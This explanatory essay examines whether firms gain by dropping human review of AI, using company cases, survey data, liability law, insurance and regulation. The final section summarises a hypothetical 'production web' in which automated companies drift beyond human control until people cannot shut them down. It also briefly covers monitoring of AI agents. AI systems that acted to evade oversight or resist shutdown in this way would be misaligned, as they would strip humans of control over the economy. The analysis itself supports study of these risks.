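General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and robots in the 1980s, partly to catch up with Japanese carmakers. At its Hamtramck plant in Detroit, robots at first damaged cars and sprayed paint on each other. In 1984 the company and Toyota opened a joint plant, NUMMI, in Fremont, California. It used fairly conventional equipment and rehired many workers from the General Motors factory that had closed there two years earlier.

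Toyota's managers ran the plant and let any worker pull a cord to report a problem. If the team could not fix it quickly, the line stopped. This applied the principle of the self-stopping loom to a process in which people noticed the faults. Womack, Jones and Roos (1990), in *The Machine That Changed the World*, compared NUMMI with an older General Motors plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and a Toyota plant in Japan:

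| Plant | Hours to assemble a car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Framingham | 31 | about 130 |
| NUMMI, Fremont | 19 | 45 |
| Toyota, Takaoka | 16 | 45 |

NUMMI stopped its line whenever workers found a serious problem and still needed about 40% less labour per car than Framingham. A stoppage reduces output, but it also keeps later cars from getting the same fault. If a line builds one car a minute and a machine starts fitting a part wrongly, an eight-hour shift produces 480 faulty cars unless somebody stops the line.

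The figures show that a factory can let its workers interrupt production and still have lower labour costs than a rival. They don't show that robots made General Motors less productive, because Framingham was not one of its highly automated plants. They also cannot isolate the effect of the cord, because Toyota changed the training, the organisation of work and the supply of parts at the same time.

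Tesla later took over the Fremont factory and tried to automate more of the work for its Model 3. It aimed to make 5,000 of these cars a week by the end of 2017 but made only about 2,400 in the whole last quarter. Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts and gave some tasks back to people. In April 2018, its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the excessive automation a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Tesla made 5,000 cars in the last week of June, partly by adding an assembly line in a large tent.

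Tesla's attempt to replace people with robots failed because the robots could not yet do some of the work reliably. The people Tesla brought in did that work themselves instead of checking the robots. Some of the tasks were also unnecessary. For example, robots had trouble placing fibreglass mats on the battery packs before Tesla found that the cars did not need the mats.

### Errors that arrive together

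Lending software and a badly programmed robot can both repeat the same mistake many times. The break-even error rate is an average, so it doesn't show this risk. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong on average. If the errors are independent, the firm can expect about 100 a year, rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. But the average would also be 1% if the software made no errors in 19 years out of 20 and got 2,000 decisions wrong in the other year, when circumstances changed.

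With the earlier figures ($2 a review, a 60% catch rate and a $500 loss that falls entirely on the firm), reviewing everything costs $20,000 a year and saves an average of $30,000 a year in both cases. But when the errors come together, the whole saving comes in the one bad year, and in the other 19 the firm pays its reviewers and sees no benefit. In those years, a rival without reviewers has the same misleading advantage as a firm that ignores the risk of a rare disaster. The reviewers may also have stopped paying attention by the time the errors occur.

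A random sample can serve as an alarm. If the firm reviews 50 decisions a month, it will normally find no errors, but in the first month of the bad year it should find about six. It can then review everything for the remaining 11 months. The costs and savings, averaged over 20 years, are:

| Policy | Cost of reviews per year | Loss prevented per year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything, every year | $20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
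| Review a sample, and everything after an alarm | about $2,100 | about $27,500 | about $25,400 |

Sampling gives early warning only if a reviewer can recognise an error soon after the software makes it. A reviewer who can recalculate an insurance payment can spot a wrong one quickly. But a bad car loan may look sound for two years, and a lender that waits for defaults to rise will have made thousands more by then. Sampling can still help if analysts check the software's assumptions against current conditions, for instance by asking whether an applicant's employer is about to lay people off.

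The firm also needs enough people to respond. Going from 50 reviews a month to more than 800 takes about 17 times as many working hours, and a crisis that affects a whole industry will make every firm look for reviewers at once. Firms without spare reviewers can instead make fewer decisions, as the small-business lenders did in March 2020, or risk less on each one. Either option reduces sales, but firms can start it the same day.

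People can also all make the same mistake. The car-loan underwriters all had a reason to approve risky loans just below the 125% limit, and Zillow's managers allegedly raised offers in every market at once. Reviewers protect a firm from correlated errors only if they use information the software lacks and have no incentive to approve its mistakes.

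## Do firms that let AI act without review gain on their rivals?

No study yet appears to link the amount of human review a firm does to its market share. Such a study would have to compare firms that use similar AI with and without review, and firms rarely publish how often their staff check the AI's work. The available evidence comes from companies that replaced staff with AI, surveys of managers, and forecasts about companies with no employees.

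The most detailed cases come from customer service. The AI usually handles simple conversations without anyone approving its replies, and passes the ones it can't handle to staff.

### Klarna hires people again

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced an AI customer service agent in 2024, laid off workers and paused hiring. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reports that by the third quarter of 2025 the agent did the work of 853 full-time employees, and Klarna said it had saved $60 million. The agent handled two-thirds of enquiries, and customers came back with the same problem 25% less often.

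But by May 2025 Klarna had started hiring people for customer service again. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained that the AI gave generic answers and couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna had also lost employees who knew the business well.

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, disputes that this was a retreat. He told Big Technology that the AI was taking on more work, such as explaining to customers why Klarna had refused them a service, which it couldn't do at first. He said the new staff would handle difficult conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced.

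Klarna also says that customers are as satisfied with the AI as with its staff. This is compatible with Leggett's account, because average satisfaction can stay the same while a minority of customers get poor service. Suppose 90% of questions are simple. If satisfaction rises from 80% to 82% for those and falls from 80% to 62% for the rest, the average stays at 80%.

The savings are hard to find in Klarna's accounts. Customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2026 they cost $58 million, up from $51 million, according to Klarna (2026). The company was also growing, so the table divides these costs by the purchases and customers in Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026):

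| Customer service and operations | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $51 million | $58 million | +14% |
| Cost per $100 of purchases | 16.3 cents | 15.8 cents | −3% |
| Cost per active customer | 46 cents | 48 cents | +5% |

Klarna had introduced the AI more than a year before this period, so the comparison misses any initial saving. The costs also include operations other than customer service and might have risen faster without AI. Even so, the figures don't suggest that Klarna's service was becoming much cheaper than a rival's.

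Klarna as a whole has done well. Revenue rose by 27% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 while operating costs rose by 16%, which Klarna credits partly to AI. City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* reports that the company has halved its workforce since the start of 2022 and revenue per employee has roughly quadrupled to $1.4 million. In November, Klarna (2026) reported that revenue growth had slowed to 12% in the third quarter and that it had made a net loss of $65 million, down $30 million from a year earlier.

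Customer service probably explains little of Klarna's growth. The company had also signed up 59% more merchants in a year and was making many more large loans. Customer service and operations cost less than 6% of revenue, so even halving that cost would allow only a small price cut.

### Salesforce cuts its support staff

Salesforce, an American company that sells software for managing customer relationships, cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs* reports that the company's AI system, Agentforce, had taken over about half of its customer conversations, or 1.5 million. Salesforce said it was receiving fewer support cases and no longer needed to fill vacant support engineer jobs.

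HR Dive reports that Marc Benioff, the chief executive, put the AI's accuracy "in the 90% range" and said there was still a lot it could not resolve. If he meant 90% to 99%, the AI made mistakes in 15,000 to 150,000 of the 1.5 million conversations, although it may have passed some of those to people. Customer satisfaction stayed steady.

Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *AI's next act*, report that Agentforce handled 3 million support conversations in just over a year and saved Salesforce $100 million a year. If each review had cost $2, checking all 3 million conversations would have cost $6 million, leaving about 94% of the saving. If checking a technical answer properly took half an hour at $40 an hour, the reviews would have cost $60 million, which is most of the saving. Customers in a live chat would also have had to wait for every reply to be checked. A company that automates its support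 can therefore save a lot compared with a rival that answers by hand, but how much it saves over a rival that also checks the AI's answers depends on how long each check takes.

The reported figures are hard to reconcile. Support cases fell by only 8% while the support staff shrank by 44%, though the remaining cases may include some that the AI resolved. The $100 million saving works out to $25,000 for each of the 4,000 jobs, much less than an American support engineer costs. Some of the staff may have moved to other jobs at Salesforce or worked in countries with lower wages, and the AI costs money to run.

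Ferrazzi and Smith, who work for a consultancy, write that the cheaper support left revenue largely unchanged. Salesforce then used an AI agent to contact hundreds of thousands of potential customers whom its sales staff had never had time to pursue. The agent passed promising ones to people and influenced more than 3,200 possible deals, though Ferrazzi and Smith don't say how much these earned. Acting without review makes more sense here, because a clumsy message usually loses only a sale that Salesforce would not have made anyway.

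Salesforce also sells Agentforce to other companies, so it has a reason to present its own experience favourably. In June 2026, it announced that it would buy Fin, a maker of customer service AI, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Salesforce was still cutting staff in August. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*, notes that the official filings for those cuts did not mention AI, although Benioff credited AI.

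### Commonwealth Bank reverses a cut

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI "voice bot" had reduced calls. The bank put the reduction at about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The Finance Sector Union disputed this in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones.

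The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week hardly justified cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week would have to spend 51 minutes on each call to be fully occupied by that many. At ten minutes a call, nine people could answer them all. The bank overestimated how much work the AI had removed, and having a person check the AI's answers would not have corrected that mistake.

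The 45 jobs were a small part of a call centre staff of about 2,400, and the bank continued to automate. In July 2026, iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported that it would extend an AI agent that directs customers to the right support. By September, the bank had cut more than 1,000 jobs that year, by the union's count, after a record annual profit of A$11 billion. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) adds that, according to the bank, more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other jobs there. The bank attributes the changes to customers' needs and new ways of working as well as technology, so the profit does not show what AI contributed.

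Other companies have also brought people back. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) describes a survey of hiring managers in the United States and Canada by the recruitment firm Robert Half. Just under a third of those who had cut a job mainly because of AI later hired someone for the same or a similar one. One of the most common reasons was that the AI needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected. This suggests that some firms underestimated the value of oversight. However, Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and about two-thirds of the managers who had cut jobs because of AI had not rehired.

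### Why review becomes the slow step in software

Programmers traditionally ask a colleague to review a change before it goes into a product. AI has made writing code much faster, but not necessarily reviewing it.

Suppose a programmer needs eight hours to write a change and a colleague needs one hour to review it. With AI, the programmer spends only half an hour on the same change, but the review still takes an hour. In 90 hours of work, a team can complete:

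| | With review | Without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the code | 10 changes | 11.25 changes | 13% |
| AI writes most of the code | 60 changes | 180 changes | 200% |

Each hour of review now displaces two new changes, compared with an eighth of a change before AI. The oversight cost h includes this lost output, so it can rise sharply even if the reviewer's wage and the time per review stay the same. The careful team could close much of the gap by reviewing faster. It would complete 120 changes if each review took 15 minutes.

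The extra changes gain a company customers only if they improve its product. Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) reports that Salesforce used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to finish a 231-day software migration in 13 days. This is about 18 times as fast, but Benioff put the overall productivity gain at 30%, so the speed of one project is a poor guide to how much faster a whole company can become.

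The same example shows the pressure on reviewers. If review normally took a tenth of the time spent on such a project, it would take 23 days, longer than the whole migration. To finish in 13 days, a company would have to use several reviewers at once, check less, or let software do some of the checking.

AI laboratories face this problem in their own work. Chan and colleagues cite Google's figure that AI generates half of its new code. They also cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said that some of the strongest engineers he has met now leave almost all their coding to AI. They point out that AI researchers could produce more code, experiments and decisions than people can review. Automation also frees people to review more, but a laboratory may prefer that they develop the next model.

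There is little data on how often AI errors get past human reviewers at these laboratories. In tests elsewhere, reviewers often missed more than half of errors, but the laboratories' reviewers may do better or worse. Chan and colleagues recommend that the laboratories record how much time researchers spend on oversight, which actions AI systems may take, and how often AI makes important decisions. They also suggest that laboratories check past work for defects that reviewers missed, though they expect this to take the most effort. Some of these figures could be commercially sensitive, so laboratories might share them only with auditors or governments.

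Continuous monitoring could reduce reviewers' work by letting them concentrate on suspicious actions. A company can record everything an AI agent does and have other software look for problems, whereas few people would accept having their every action watched at work. OpenAI and Anthropic are both exploring this kind of monitoring. Errors that the monitoring software doesn't recognise would still get through.

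### What companies say they allow

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site, that asked whether companies let AI agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, without human review. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at companies that used autonomous agents said their company already allowed this for certain changes or was working to allow it within a year. In August, 56% said so.

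The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies that used such agents. Their answers were:

| Policy on changes without human review | Share in August |
|---|---|
| Already allow some low-risk changes or agents | 32% |
| Working to allow them within a year | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 42% |

The share that expected to keep human review had been only 20% in July. The share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell among respondents with the final say on buying AI, from 88% to 61%, so the higher proportion of these respondents in August does not explain the shift.

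The decline may still be weak evidence about companies in general. VentureBeat surveyed different people each month, all volunteers from its readers and panel members. Even in a random sample of 118 people, chance could move a figure of 56% by about nine points in either direction. The headline figure also combines current practice with plans, and fewer than a third of these companies already let agents make any such changes.

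Failures may have made some companies more cautious. Among respondents whose companies test AI before releasing it, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. VentureBeat's figures do not show whether a person had also approved those releases, so it is unclear how many failures human review would have prevented. Companies' spending plans changed little. In July, 31% of respondents expected human review to be the kind of reliability spending that would grow most, compared with 30% in August.

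A larger survey shows how widely managers support oversight in principle. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy to imagine that their firm needed extra capacity for work usually done by new employees. A random half of the managers read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data. The others read about tasks that required judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations.

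Managers who read about complex tasks rather than standardised ones were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also rated human review of the AI's results as more important, but only by 0.15 points among the 1,205 managers who answered all the relevant questions. This difference was small partly because managers rated the importance of review at 4.32 out of 5 even for standardised tasks. Managers at firms that used more kinds of AI rated it slightly higher, so there is no sign here that experience with AI makes managers care less about review.

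The question did not include the cost of review, however, so managers who called review very important may not be willing to pay for it. Experienced staff could do the reviewing, but only 10% of the same managers thought AI would lead their firm to hire more of them over the next two years, and 25% thought it would hire fewer.

### Companies with no employees

The consultancy BCG expects much stronger competition from companies that have no human staff. It asks insurance executives to imagine a rival that has no underwriters or claims adjusters, charges 50% less and settles claims in minutes. Such a company would pay no wages and could copy its AI agents as it gained customers. BCG expects AI-only firms to appear first in digital businesses such as software development, algorithmic trading and online marketing.

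BCG also says that no true AI-only firm exists yet, and that one might take five years or 15 to appear. AI agents have improved a great deal since BCG wrote this in late 2025, so the technical obstacles it lists are a poor guide to what is possible now. But customers may still doubt whether a new insurer with no staff will pay their claims. BCG sells advice to the established companies that such rivals would threaten, and much of its article explains how they should prepare. This gives BCG a reason to make the threat sound urgent, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

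BCG cites investment as evidence that the idea is being taken seriously. AI companies raised about $116 billion in venture capital in the first half of 2025, more than in all of 2024. More than a tenth of the start-ups BCG examined aimed to automate whole teams or departments. These figures reflect investors' hopes and don't show whether the products can run a company or win it customers.

The firms that come closest to letting AI act without review still employ people. Lemonade, a largely automated insurer, sends doubtful claims to staff. Klarna halved its workforce and then hired people for difficult conversations. Both have grown, so a company can expand while automating much of its routine work, but neither example shows what would happen if a company removed its remaining staff.

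An AI-only firm could still have human oversight. BCG expects such firms to buy it from other companies, for instance by having licensed doctors review a healthcare AI's decisions. The firm's owner could also watch its agents and stop them.

Human review would add little to an automated insurer's costs. Suppose a traditional insurer charges each customer $100 a year and spends $65 of it on claims. A rival that paid out the same amount in claims but charged $50 would lose $15 per customer, even if it had no other costs. If it charged $70, it would have $5 left for computing, marketing and profit. If there were one claim a year for every ten customers and human review cost $2 per claim, review would cost 20 cents per customer. The rival could keep that review and still charge almost 30% less than the traditional insurer.

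## Can law and liability remove the advantage of skipping oversight?

A firm can profit from dropping a useful check when other people bear most of the loss from its errors. The law can make the firm pay for those errors, or it can require the same oversight of every competitor. Firms could also agree among themselves to keep people involved, but that may break competition law.

### Making the firm pay for its errors

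Liability raises the borne share, s. In the earlier example, a $2 review catches 60% of errors, each error does $500 of harm, and the software is wrong 1.5% of the time. With no wrongful overrides, the break-even condition gives the share of the loss at which review starts to pay:

break-even s = h / (p·d·L) = 2 / (1.5% × 60% × 500) ≈ 44%

A firm that drops the check gains 87 cents per decision when it bears a quarter of the cost of its errors, but loses 25 cents per decision if the courts raise that share to half.

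Many victims never sue. If each error causes a $500 loss and only one in four leads to compensation, the firm bears a quarter of the total loss. A court could correct this by awarding $2,000 to each victim who does sue, but it would have to know what share of errors go uncompensated.

Liability also lets a firm drop a review that is no longer worthwhile. In the same example, a firm that pays for all its errors will stop reviewing once the error rate falls below 0.67%, and society is better off if it does.

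### When the firm cannot pay

A firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so one that could not pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. In the earlier disaster example, a check costs $3 million a year and removes a 5% yearly chance of a $100 million loss. A firm with $20 million in assets can lose only that much, so the check is worth $1 million a year to it. Only a firm with more than $60 million in assets has a reason to pay for the check. Poorly funded firms therefore have an advantage over well-funded ones, and a large company might get the same advantage by running its AI through a subsidiary with few assets.

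In July 2013, an unattended oil train rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, derailed and killed 47 people. The railway had C$25 million of liability insurance and filed for bankruptcy the following month. Other companies paid most of the compensation, which came to more than C$400 million.

The law can require firms to hold enough insurance, but this encourages checking only if the insurer can see whether a firm checks. In the disaster example, an insurer would charge at least $5 million a year without the check and much less with it, so the firm would gain by spending $3 million on the check. If the insurer charged everyone the same premium, the firm would skip the check.

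### Harm without an owner, and blame for the reviewer

Victims also need someone to sue. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines tax-filing software that keeps running after the record of its owner has disappeared. The government cannot easily tax its income, so the software can undercut similar services whose owners are known and may eventually displace them. The same applies to damages, because an owner nobody can find pays none. Fagan suggests letting whoever first takes control of such software own it, with a bounty if ownership alone would not make the effort worthwhile. This would give later victims someone to sue, but might not help earlier ones.

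A firm can also escape part of the loss if the law blames the person who should have caught the error. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In civil cases, employers usually have to pay for their employees' mistakes, so a firm can shift blame more easily if its reviewers are outside contractors.

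Suppose a firm can shift three-quarters of the loss to whoever signs off a decision. It can pay $2 for a careful review or 50 cents for someone to approve everything without looking. At an error rate of 1.5%, the average costs per decision are:

| | Firm's cost | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Careful reviewer | $2.75 | $5.00 |
| Reviewer who approves everything | $2.38 | $8.00 |

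The firm does best with the reviewer who prevents nothing. An informed reviewer would demand far more than 50 cents to take on an average loss of $5.63, so the arrangement works only if reviewers underestimate the risk or have too little money to cover the loss.

### Sharing liability with the AI's maker

Most firms buy their AI from someone else, so the law must also decide how much its maker should pay. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a user who buys predictions from a single AI maker. Suppose a doctor uses AI to detect a disease. If it reports the disease, the doctor can make an effort to find out whether treatment would help this particular patient. If not, the doctor withholds the treatment, which also prevents harm in case the AI was wrong. To the doctor, a complete check is worth

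doctor's share of liability × error rate the doctor expects × chance that the check rules out treatment × harm

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, half of checks rule out treatment, and a mistake does $10,000 of harm, the check is worth $500 to a doctor who bears full liability. A doctor with automation bias who believes the error rate is 5% values it at only $250. If the AI's maker assumes half the liability, the check is worth $125 to that doctor.

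Obidzinski and Oytana find that the user should bear all the liability if users have no automation bias. The user then checks as much as is worthwhile and pays more for a more accurate AI, which gives the maker the right incentive to improve it. Users with automation bias check too little and may also misjudge improvements in accuracy. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92% but users believe it has risen from 92% to 96%, they overpay, and the maker spends too much on accuracy. If they underestimate the improvement, the maker spends too little.

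Moving some liability to the maker can help, but it also gives users less reason to check. When users overrate improvements, the maker responds by choosing a lower accuracy, closer to the level that is worth its cost. Users then trust the AI less and may check more. When users underrate improvements, the maker may raise or lower accuracy. Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that the best split of liability depends on details that vary between products, so their model doesn't support a general rule.

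They also assume that both sides can pay. They cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found that it may be best to make manufacturers share liability when users cannot pay in full. This seems a stronger reason to hold AI makers liable, because many firms that use AI are much smaller than the companies that supply it. Within a firm, the employer pays the damages but an employee does the checking, so liability improves the checking only if the employer can motivate the employee.

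The European Union extended its product liability rules to software in 2024, but in February 2025 it withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI.

### What insurers cover

Business insurance has often covered AI errors without mentioning AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, cyber policies could cover data breaches that involve AI, while errors-and-omissions policies for technology companies could cover software failures.

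Insurers are now adding exclusions for generative AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions, three of which Insurance Journal (2026) describes. The broadest applies to general liability policies and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The definition of generative AI quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, so it would apply to most AI agents.

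The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money. The exclusion applies to any use or development of AI, and even to a policyholder's failure to identify AI-generated content from someone else. A firm could therefore have no cover when its human reviewer misses an error.

In July, a drafter of the standard exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies were silent on AI and that the market had no clear standard. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Cyber or property insurance may still cover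 lost business when, for example, a logistics platform fails, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

An insurance exclusion for AI risks gives a well-funded firm more reason to check for errors, because it must pay for them itself. If a firm has few assets, the exclusion mainly hurts the firm's victims, who may go uncompensated. A premium that depended on the firm's precautions would work better in both cases. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects that some insurers may charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them.

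Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, plans to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk with its own money. It has raised $10 million, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such an insurer has no reason to care whether a person or a program catches an error. Liability encourages firms to prevent harm, but they will still drop human reviewers if software prevents it more cheaply.

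### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act directly requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, overrule it and stop the system safely.

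The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it, so the Act generally allows a human on the loop. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) put the cost of oversight at €7,764 per AI product. This consists of €6,400 a year for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 for software and €864 for training and other staff time. According to the study, the figure depends on many assumptions, including what counts as meaningful oversight. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that oversight would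 cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or about 3% to 5% of the price of an average high-risk system.

That money would pay for few reviews of individual decisions. A tenth of a full-time job is about four hours a week, enough for 80 three-minute reviews. At that pace, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would need 5,000 hours to review them all, which would cost $200,000 at $40 an hour. The official estimates therefore fit the cost of having someone monitor the system and occasionally step in.

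The duty has not yet taken effect. It was due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it starts on August 2, 2028. The EU said it postponed the duty because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

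Systems already on the market when the duty starts are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore avoid a cost that a rival launching in January 2028 would bear. The advantage may not last long if the company must keep redesigning its software.

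### Train crews and truck operators

Crew-size rules for trains and trucks show how much the cost of a mandate depends on the oversight ratio. If an extra crew member costs $30 an hour, the added hourly cost per container is 15 cents on a train carrying 200 containers and $30 on a truck carrying one.

In 2024 the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) adopted a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. The evidence that a second crew member improves safety is weak. When the FRA first proposed such a rule in 2016, it acknowledged that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe, and it withdrew the proposal in 2019. The train in the Lac-Mégantic disaster had a one-person crew, and Canada responded by requiring two people on trains carrying dangerous goods. But Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the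 accident.

The American rule also provides little evidence on whether customers move to rivals it does not cover. Most freight trains already had two people aboard, so the rule did not suddenly make rail more expensive than road. It could matter more if trucks no longer need drivers while trains still need two people.

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, so they provide no evidence about safety. An operator paid $30 an hour in a truck averaging 50 miles an hour would add 60 cents a mile, compared with about 9 cents for Waymo's remote agents. The requirement would therefore remove most of the labour saving that makes automation attractive.

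Aurora launched its driverless truck service in Texas in 2025, when California still barred heavy driverless trucks from its roads. Looser rules may have drawn Aurora to Texas, but the state also has busy freight routes and good weather. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked for one. A supplier can therefore keep a person on board even where the law does not require one.

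### Why rivals cannot simply agree to keep people involved

Two competitors might agree to keep their reviewers so that neither could gain by dropping them. In the earlier example of competition on quantity, the two firms sell 38 units at $62 if both review and 40 units at $60 if neither does. If customers see no difference in quality, the agreement leaves them with fewer units at a higher price, which is what antitrust law is meant to prevent.

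Good intentions may not protect the firms from antitrust liability. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. Customers who win a US antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). A company can legally decide on its own to slow down, so the subscribers will have to show that the leaders did more than express similar opinions.

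Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked antitrust experts about such a waiver. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Legislation avoids the problem, because companies that obey a law do not need an agreement with each other, and American law generally lets rivals lobby together for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes one that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A laboratory that waited alone would give its rivals two or three months to catch up or pull ahead, but a legal requirement would delay all laboratories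 equally, except those abroad. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control.

### The case against mandates

A law can require a firm to have a reviewer, but it cannot easily make the reviewer pay attention. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act places the duty to raise awareness of automation bias mainly on AI makers, although the bias also depends on how the system is designed and where it is used, and that the duty is hard to enforce. If reviewers catch only 12% of errors, as in the weakest X-ray experiments, a $2 review prevents an average of 90 cents of harm at an error rate of 1.5%. Requiring every firm to carry out such reviews would remove the advantage of skipping them, but the reviews would cost more than the harm they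 prevented.

Mandates can also protect large, established firms. A fixed cost of €7,764 is €7.76 per decision for a firm that makes 1,000 decisions a year and 8 cents for one that makes 100,000. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) acknowledges that small developers of high-risk AI would bear costs similar to those of large ones. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, objected that the estimates ignored small firms that might not invest in AI because of the cost (Voss, 2022). Rules can protect an older way of working too, as American trading rules protected the New York Stock Exchange's slow floor trading until Regulation NMS.

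The European Commission expected compliance with the AI Act to cost €100 million to €500 million in total by 2025, because only 5% to 15% of AI applications would count as high-risk. Some critics have exaggerated the cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI and cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), a research institute that worked on the Commission's study, rejected this claim as a misuse of its figures.

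A more serious objection is that required oversight can make results worse. Companies that responded to the Commission's consultation warned that human intervention could reduce accuracy and would be too slow for tasks such as avoiding a car accident. For example, if software is wrong 0.3% of the time, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors but overturns 1% of its correct decisions, the final error rate rises to about 1.1%.

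Even if oversight makes each machine safer, its cost can keep people using more dangerous alternatives. Suppose human-driven trucks have ten serious crashes per 100 million miles, driverless trucks have two, and driverless trucks with an operator on board have one. Requiring an operator would halve the crash rate of driverless trucks. But if the extra cost shifted more than a ninth of their miles back to human-driven trucks, total crashes would rise.

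## Could competition push human oversight out of the whole economy?

When one firm drops human oversight to gain an advantage, its rivals have a reason to do the same. Some AI researchers argue that this could continue until people no longer control the economy. No economy works like this yet, so their argument relies on models and hypothetical scenarios.

### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch imagines software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated companies increasingly trade with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from other firms. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that the companies do any harm. By the time people realise that the companies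 are not acting in humanity's interest, society depends on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

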